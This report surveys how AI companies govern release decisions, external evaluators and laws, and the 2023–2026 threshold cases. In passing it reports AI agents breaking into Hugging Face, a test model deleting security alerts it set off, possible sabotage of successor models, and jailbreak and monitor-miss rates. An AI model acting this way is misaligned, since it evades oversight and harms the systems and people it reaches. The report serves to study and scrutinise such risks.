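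In an update on its voluntary commitments before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said that its board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company resolves safety concerns. Under the framework, the board may also reverse a decision or order a different course. But a release doesn't need the committee's approval, so it goes ahead unless directors step in. They can do so only if they learn of a problem in time, and much of their information comes from the executives they oversee.

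The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, state attorneys general secured commitments from it about safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that has followed the restructuring, describes these decisions as the narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control. The group argues that the nonprofit must therefore answer for the Hugging Face break-in, including how staff supervised the models and how quickly they resumed training. If the group is right, state officials do not need an AI law to question a decision to proceed. But the Foundation has a financial interest in such decisions, since it owned about a quarter of the company after the restructuring.

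OpenAI itself judged that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, ran alignment evaluations for OpenAI's system card. Their results gave OpenAI more evidence, but the framework did not require either organisation's consent.

Changes to the framework follow the same process, in which the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. The rewrite that Axios reported in August could redistribute these powers, and the executives who could gain or lose power will decide on it first.

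### Anthropic

At Anthropic, internal experts draft a Risk Report and collect colleagues' feedback on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make what version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. Both officials have to approve the report, so it seems either could block it, but the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

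Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions made under it and receives reports of violations, which is an unusual combination of jobs. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is also a founder, so both of the people deciding whether to go ahead had founders' stakes in the company.

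The board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if marginal-risk reasoning plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. GovAI describes this approval as applying when the decision is partly based on marginal risk, but that broader condition only triggers the extra analysis. Executives can decide by themselves if they conclude that the risk is low, but they need approval from the board and the Trust if they conclude that the risk is high and rivals' models are just as dangerous. Executives who want to move quickly would therefore have a reason to conclude that the risk is low.

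The Trust is the body with the least to gain from a release. Anthropic designed it to have trustees with no financial stake in the company and gave it the power to elect a majority of the board. It could in principle replace directors who tolerated a reckless decision, but that would be a slow way to stop a release. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the Trust's only role in external review was to be consulted on the choice of reviewers. Since version 3.2, dated 29 April 2026, it can request a review and must approve the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly.

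Other internal checks have become weaker. In version 3.0, the company promised comments from "separate internal reviewers", but in version 3.4 it promises only to solicit internal feedback. In version 3.0, the company also promised to give the final, unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees get the unredacted report and the rest get one with minimal redactions. A company has good reasons to limit who sees its most sensitive information, but doing so leaves fewer people who could notice if the public version were misleading.

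### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers also keep the decision inside the company. Version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, named three internal councils that might review the response when a model reached an alert threshold: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Google would choose which of them were appropriate. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a leadership team could approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. In its framework of August 2025, xAI planned to give each major risk an "owner" responsible for reducing it, but gave little detail on who would approve a release.

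The table below covers OpenAI and Anthropic, which describe their procedures most fully.

| Body | Can it stop a model? | Interest in going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | No, it advises | Company leaders whom top management appoints |
| OpenAI's chief executive or designee | Yes, makes the final decision | Responsible for the company's commercial success |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Yes, if it steps in | Part of a nonprofit with a large stake in the company |
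| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, they make the final decision | Both were founders with shares when Kaplan took the post |
| Anthropic's board | Yes, by withholding approval in marginal-risk cases, and otherwise through its general power over management | Some directors hold shares |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only by withholding approval in marginal-risk cases, or indirectly through the board | None by design |

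Nearly everyone who can directly hold back a model has some interest in releasing it. They can still decide honestly, since a disaster would hurt them badly too. But a delay is certain to cost the company money right away, while the harm it prevents is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people.

### How staff can report a breach

Employees are often the first to know that a company has skipped a test or interpreted a definition too loosely. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or under their own names, and offers more than one recipient, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and update the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not.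 It tells the board at once about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and "may" also tell the public.

In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated reporting policy, which lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation. This addition is useful because many problems start as doubts about what a rule means, and an engineer may not want to formally accuse a colleague to get an answer. Anthropic also promises that non-disparagement clauses will not prevent current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

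OpenAI employees can use its Raising Concerns Policy to report possible violations of the Preparedness Framework. They can also request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. Through such a request, an employee could find out that leadership had overruled the group, which the public might never learn.

California's SB 53 bars large developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on an unrelated product who noticed a problem might not qualify. The companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses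 it.

All these channels work best for breaches of a clear rule. An employee can prove that nobody ran a required test, but would find it much harder to prove that the chief executive was wrong to find a safeguard "sufficient", because the policy leaves that judgement to the chief executive. Anthropic's annual third-party compliance review has the same limit, since it checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were sound.

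### External review of Risk Reports

Anthropic must arrange a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic has concluded that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report counts as significantly redacted if the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that readers of the public version could not meaningfully assess its conclusions.

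The first condition makes review compulsory only after Anthropic has decided that a model has reached the threshold, which is the question on which an outside opinion would be most valuable. While the company believes a model is just below the threshold, it doesn't have to let anyone check. The Trust can now request a review, which partly closes this gap, but someone at the Trust must first suspect that a check is needed.

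A reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Reviewers should know how tests can mislead, and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. They see the report with only the redactions that the law or the company's legal rights require. They may publicly criticise its reasoning, its redactions or Anthropic's own conduct, as long as they don't reveal confidential details.

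The timetable makes it hard for a review to influence the decision. The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide before the report goes to the board and the Trust. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it, so a review may appear more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic says it will try to work towards having reviews finished before the board and Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

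A review can reveal uncertainty that a public report leaves out, as METR's work on the August 2026 Risk Report shows. The public version put the research speed-up, on which Anthropic's threshold depended, below a factor of two, but the private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic considered its central estimate of just under two more likely too high than too low, yet added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

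Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's review, so readers got METR's judgement without all the evidence behind it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the missing material. The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the 15 July models it assessed. If METR had thought those models too dangerous to use, it could not have told the public until long after Anthropic had started using them.

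### Testers from outside

Companies have used outside testers for longer, usually for a short period before a release. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework calls for independent evaluation of capabilities when the company thinks a deployment warrants deeper testing and a third party is "available and feasible". OpenAI therefore decides both whether to seek an outside evaluation and how to respond to it. Its planned Frontier Risk Council, which Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* in December, is also an advisory group, made up of experienced cyber defenders.

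A company can also control what testers publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it good access for this kind of test: the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR rightly disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers still cannot know what METR would have published without those terms.

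Testing only the finished model also misses dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened well before any release. A misaligned model in internal use could also tamper with its successor. And many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a tester can't learn about those procedures by sending questions to the model. Apollo was seeking to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the Hugging Face case supports it well.

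### Evaluators embedded in companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and so promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving this access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risk. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

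The publication terms are better than in earlier arrangements. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, according to a company statement quoted by Сизов (2026) in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

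On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined task. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results) and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes all four choices but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged.

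Apollo's agreement lets OpenAI ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish anything it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been off during a training run, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish this. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

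| Evaluator and company | Access | Company's control over publication | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | Final model, a version without guardrails, and raw reasoning | Review and approval of the post | No |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Similar to staff who assess risk | Redactions in agreed categories, no veto | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Redactions, and confirmation of what staff say | No |

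The harshest criticism is based on the last column. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't revoke. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors work for a public authority with legal powers, while METR works inside Anthropic because the company invited it.

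Gyges is right about authority and has a good point about independence. Anthropic's rules for formal reviewers exclude relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends or people who share an office building. But his conclusion is too strong. METR's review had practical value because it showed that Anthropic was less sure in private than in public about crossing its threshold. Revoking METR's access would also embarrass Anthropic publicly, which gives METR some influence even without formal power.

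Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Of these three, access has improved the most since September. Six people is a small team for a company of Anthropic's size. METR is also working at OpenAI, so the same nonprofit is now a main outside check on two rivals. Executives at both companies can still go ahead despite a critical finding.

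### What the law adds

California, New York and the European Union have each turned some voluntary practices into legal duties. The table sets out the main differences.

| Law | When it applies | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | From 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same, after amendments | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the amended law |
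| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled in the EU |

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its thresholds, its safeguards and how it decides whether to deploy a model, and then to do what it has described. It doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model. The state could enforce a promise to halt if the developer's document contained one, but the developer writes the document and can change it. OpenAI, for example, publishes material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework within 30 days of making them and gives its reasons. Its legal department oversees updates, and the board's Safety and Security Committee sees the material ones.

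Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from the documents it writes to comply with these laws. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic wrote that it would address requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance frameworks. This is sensible because the laws define catastrophe differently. It also lets a company make its most ambitious promises in its voluntary policy, where a prosecutor is least likely to enforce them.

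Even a written rule can be hard to apply. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework partly supports both readings, because it mentions long-range autonomy when describing the risk but not when listing the safeguards a High model needs. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty for breaking SB 53.

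The New York legislature's original RAISE Act would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have decided whether a company should have deployed its model. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

The EU's rules go furthest in subjecting this decision to outside review. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter promises to proceed with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must first take further measures, which may include withholding or withdrawing the model. The company sets the criteria for what is acceptable, so it still partly judges itself, but the Commission's AI Office can challenge its judgement. Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one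 already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The AI Act, which underlies the Code, also applies to companies that refuse to sign and gives the Commission its power over the European market.

The penalties differ much more than the duties do. California could fine a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue at most $1 million per violation (0.005 percent of revenue), while the EU could fine it up to $600 million (3 percent). A company considering whether to delay a major model by a month might ignore California's fine, but its board would have to discuss the EU's.

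Under OpenAI's framework, the board of OpenAI Ireland oversees systemic risk for the EU. The company also records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. These records may be one of the EU law's most useful effects, because a regulator investigating an accident could use them to compare what executives knew with what they decided.

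### The US government's power over releases

Since June 2026 the US government has had more practical influence over releases than any state has under these laws. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. A company could in theory decline to take part, or release a model after officials had raised concerns.

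The events of that month cast doubt on the word "voluntary". On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is, in practice, a licensing system. A company that has seen a rival lose its most advanced models for almost three weeks is unlikely to treat an official request as optional.

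This is a real veto held by people with no shares in the company, as critics of self-judgement have asked for. But it has little connection to the companies' promises. Export controls exist to protect national security and foreign policy interests, and officials can use them or decline to use them whether or not a model has crossed a threshold in anyone's framework. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework, so outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

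Taking a model off the market also does not by itself stop training or internal use. A government that wanted to enforce something like OpenAI's halt clause would need powers over development as well.

### Inside and outside judgement

Companies have good reasons to make these judgements themselves. Their staff know how they trained a model, which tests failed for mundane technical reasons and what the next version will probably be able to do. They can also act quickly. OpenAI's rule for pausing suspicious activity allows about an hour from detection to decision, which no outside committee could meet. The few outside organisations that can assess a frontier model well are also already stretched across several companies.

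A company's advantages in access, speed and expertise have become weaker arguments for leaving outsiders without power. An embedded evaluator can see much of what an employee sees. Most decisions to release a model or resume a large training run take days or weeks, so speed matters much less for them than in an emergency. Expertise doesn't remove the pressure that Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic. If anything, it makes people better at finding a respectable argument for the answer they want.

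Outside judges have biases too. An evaluator with a veto would take much of the blame for a disaster and get little credit for a useful product, so it might delay models too often. An evaluator that relies on companies for future contracts might be too lenient. A government can be independent of a company and still favour or punish it for political reasons. Independence therefore depends on who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them and whether they have to publish their reasons.

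The most promising arrangement would divide decisions by urgency. Company staff should be able to stop a model immediately, without approval. The company could need an outside body's agreement before releasing a model that exceeds one of its highest capability thresholds or restarting work it had halted. This would require independent judgement where commercial pressure is strongest, without affecting routine releases.

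An outside review might delay a release less than expected. Anthropic asks its reviewers to comment within 30 days, and the federal framework already provides for government access for up to 30 days before a release. If a company gave the reviewers and the government the model and the evidence on the same day, the outside review could finish before the release without adding to the wait.

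## What companies did when thresholds came near, 2023 to mid-2026

Between September 2023 and July 2026, no AI company publicly reported that it had stopped training a model because the model met a written threshold. Companies did add safeguards, and Anthropic withheld one powerful model from general release. Companies also missed some of their own requirements and changed others shortly before those requirements would have applied.

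| Date | Event | How it compares with the promise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic admits late and incomplete tests | Duty missed |
| March–April 2025 | Google DeepMind publishes its safety report weeks after releasing its leading model | Late report |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its ASL-3 security standard | Standard changed near the deadline |
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards | Safeguards added on time |
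| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Safeguards added on time |
| August 2025 | xAI publishes its finished framework | Duty missed, by six months |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | Misuse safeguards added on time, misalignment safeguards in dispute |
| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic publishes a sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 | Extra promise kept |
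| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview for selected partners only | Release restricted, risk discussion arguably late |

### The faults Anthropic found in its first year

In October 2024 Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed its policy in the first year. Besides the late tests, the weak elicitation and the missing sixfold buffer, it reported a fourth shortfall, in testing whether a model could work autonomously. Staff had replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy with a different test without amending the policy, though on one reading they had to amend it. Anthropic thought the new test better measured whether a model could do tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

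Anthropic concluded that the shortfalls posed minimal risk. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* described some of them as procedural, a fair description of a test that ran three days late. The missing buffer was more serious, because the buffer made it reasonably safe to keep training between tests. Without it, Anthropic relied on observations and rough predictions. It considered these good enough while abilities improved smoothly, but thought it might need numerical predictions later.

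Anthropic addressed three of the four shortfalls by changing the requirement. Its new policy allowed more time between tests, dropped the sixfold buffer and clarified the wording about replacing tests. For the fourth, weak elicitation, it changed its practice instead, by tracking such gaps systematically. The company deserves credit for publishing these shortfalls, since outsiders could hardly have discovered most of them. But a policy revised to match what the company managed to do gives little idea of what it would do if compliance required a large sacrifice.

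### Claude Opus 4 and the first use of ASL-3

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had started preparing them after its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that model was far enough below the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to need only ASL-2. But it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic decided to protect its next most advanced model more strongly whether or not that model needed it. It wanted to be ready in advance and expected its first attempt to need many fixes.

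Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of these tasks, including ones about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible" (quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*). Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller step forward, did not come near the threshold.

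Anthropic called the safeguards precautionary because it had not determined that Opus 4 needed them. That description is a little generous. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company's policy required stronger safeguards for any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, so on the most natural reading of the policy, it had to apply ASL-3 or hold the model back.

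The safeguards were a manageable burden. The classifiers that screen conversations used a "moderate" amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. The security standard called for 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security, and Anthropic narrowly met it with 5.2 percent, including people in "security-adjacent roles". Anthropic had also added more than 100 security controls. It did not report delaying the model.

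Some of the protections for Opus 4 were still limited. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. One of the more original security measures, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, was preliminary. Testers had found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for them. The company didn't claim that the first version of its protections was perfect, and it reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

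This is the best example from the period of an if-then commitment working as its designers hoped. Anthropic saw a threshold coming and built the safeguards early, so it had no need to pause. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether Anthropic would have paused if the safeguards had not been ready.

### The standard that changed eight days before

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to cover. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The main text still listed "internal employees" among the people from whom Anthropic had to protect its weights.

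The exclusion covered sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. An employee could therefore count as sophisticated because of their job, without any particular skill at theft. Anthropic called the revision minor but did not publish how many employees fell into this group, so outsiders could not tell whether the footnote excluded a dozen people or most of the technical staff.

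Anthropic did have controls to protect its weights from these people. Any employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. These are sensible controls against an insider acting alone, but the policy no longer required them to be good enough to stop an insider with this kind of access.

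Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it could already have met the older standard. If it could, it had little reason to change the standard that week. If it could not, the amendment may have allowed it to launch Opus 4 on time with its safeguards officially in place. Anthropic could have avoided this suspicion by making the change months earlier, or by launching under the old wording and admitting the gap.

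Obsolete reported a second change that affected the same launch. Anthropic released Opus 4 without publishing the warning tests for ASL-4, which it had promised in 2023 to define first. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. That was true, but the 2023 promise had also covered the warning tests. Anthropic had recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but the main list of versions did not clearly mention it.

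Dropping the tests mattered more for later models than for Opus 4, which Anthropic had determined did not need ASL-4. Outsiders could have held the company to those tests when it developed later models.

### OpenAI's first High rating in biology

OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later with ChatGPT agent, a tool that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. OpenAI therefore needed its safeguards for that level in place before release.

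The evidence on ChatGPT Agent's biological risk was mixed. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard questions that mostly required a thorough literature search. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model. It did about as well as o3 on tasks that didn't depend on finding and combining many sources. All the models OpenAI tested were worse than the median expert at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

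OpenAI also invited seven experts to spend three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. The experts thought it could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students. But they found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars.

OpenAI applied the High safeguards because its earlier models had already been very close to the threshold. It reasoned that several improvements could each look minor but together move a model past it.

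*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* notes that the decision made OpenAI's argument for safety depend on its safeguards for the first time. Before that, the company could argue that its models were not capable enough to be dangerous, so a weak filter mattered less.

Within a year, OpenAI was routinely applying the High rating. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* applied it to gpt-5-thinking in biology, and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* was the first to apply it to a model from the company's Instant line in both biology and cybersecurity. Once a company has built safeguards for one model, using them on the next takes fairly little extra work, which makes it easier to apply the rating as a precaution.

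### The first High rating in cybersecurity

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* warned that the company's models would probably soon cross the High threshold for cybersecurity. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having crossed that threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how OpenAI assessed the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI studied past attacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack on a large scale or avoid detection. It set a pass mark on a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. The model solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, while GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight. In one of them, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key in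 a log, used it to delete the alerts it had set off, and then finished the task.

The model had to pass the tests to be rated High, but passing did not prove that it deserved the rating. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model solved none of the separate challenges that the security company Irregular had built to resemble realistic multi-stage attacks. OpenAI therefore wrote that it could not rule out High capability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful and called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

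OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and tracked suspicious accounts. Logged-in users got the advanced abilities by default, but those who often used the riskier ones had to verify their identity to keep them. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, the company also sent high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 and expected this rerouting to affect a very small share of traffic.

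The tests of these safeguards were not very reassuring:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Hired testers look for jailbreaks that work on all six sample requests | 6 found in 1,375 hours |
| Hired testers look for dangerous content that the monitor misses | 132 confirmed misses in 2,151 hours |
| UK AI Security Institute tries to build a general jailbreak | Succeeded in about 10 hours, and got through on 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 attempts |
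| Monitor judges deliberately difficult examples of model responses | Caught 89 percent of the dangerous ones, but about three quarters of its alarms were false |

The hired testers needed about 229 hours for each complete jailbreak, or nearly six weeks of full-time work, which would deter a casual attacker. The British institute's result suggests that a skilled team could be much faster, although the institute used a different set of requests and many retries. OpenAI also noted that its more skilled testing groups had succeeded in less time. A company should worry most about skilled attackers, since the threshold concerns serious attacks.

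OpenAI concluded that it had sufficiently minimised the risk. It argued that jailbreaks would be hard to find, that it could still detect and ban people who found one, and that it would fix jailbreaks as it learned of them. The hired testers had also attacked only one layer of the protection, using earlier models. The argument is reasonable, but another company could have waited a month to improve the monitor given the same results. The framework would have allowed either decision, because it sets no maximum number of jailbreaks.

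### The safeguards OpenAI did not apply

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned different safeguards, those against misalignment during large-scale internal use. OpenAI did not claim to have met the framework's requirement for them. It had been monitoring its internal use of coding models for five months, but only after the fact, and wrote in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal deployment.

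OpenAI argued in its defence that the requirement covered only models with long-range autonomy. It wrote in the card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*) that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that the company's own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

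One part of the framework supports this reading. OpenAI listed long-range autonomy as a research category and required a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model with both long-range autonomy and High capability. This rule would be odd to add if every High cyber model already needed the safeguards. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

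OpenAI's conclusion about autonomy was also weak. The company admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy, and the Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. In the same system card, OpenAI reported that a US government testing centre had seen GPT-5.3-Codex keep making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This makes it harder to rule out that the model could carry out a whole attack undirected, which is how the framework defines the ability, but doesn't prove that it could.

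OpenAI treated doubt in two different ways in the same document. It could not rule out that the model was High in cybersecurity, so it applied its safeguards against misuse, which were ready. It could not reliably measure long-range autonomy either, but there it relied on a lack of evidence and did not apply the safeguards, which were unfinished. The model's low rate of deceptive behaviour in tests partly justifies this decision because it made harm less likely, but it isn't a reason to think the rule did not apply.

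A company is entitled to clarify a badly written rule, but OpenAI's reading is harder to accept because it published the clarification on the day it released the first model to which the rule could apply. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the California law lets a company write its own plan and change it. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

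In July 2026, Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. Agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face that summer, which made the danger much less hypothetical.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

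In February 2026, Anthropic responded to its doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 by writing a sabotage risk report, a small burden compared with a pause. It published the report five days after releasing the model.

Early in the training of its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be unusually capable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting staff use an early version widely, the first time it had done this. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February, the day the company's rewritten policy took effect.

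Staff then found that Mythos could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release, giving up ordinary sales of the most capable model it had. It gave the model to a limited number of partners for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find flaws before attackers had similar tools. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making the model generally available.

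This was the clearest case in the first half of 2026 of a company holding back a model because of its capabilities. But Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the decision did "not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic judged that the catastrophic risks the policy did cover remained low. The policy therefore wouldn't require Anthropic to hold back a similar model in the future, or stop it from releasing one because a competitor was about to.

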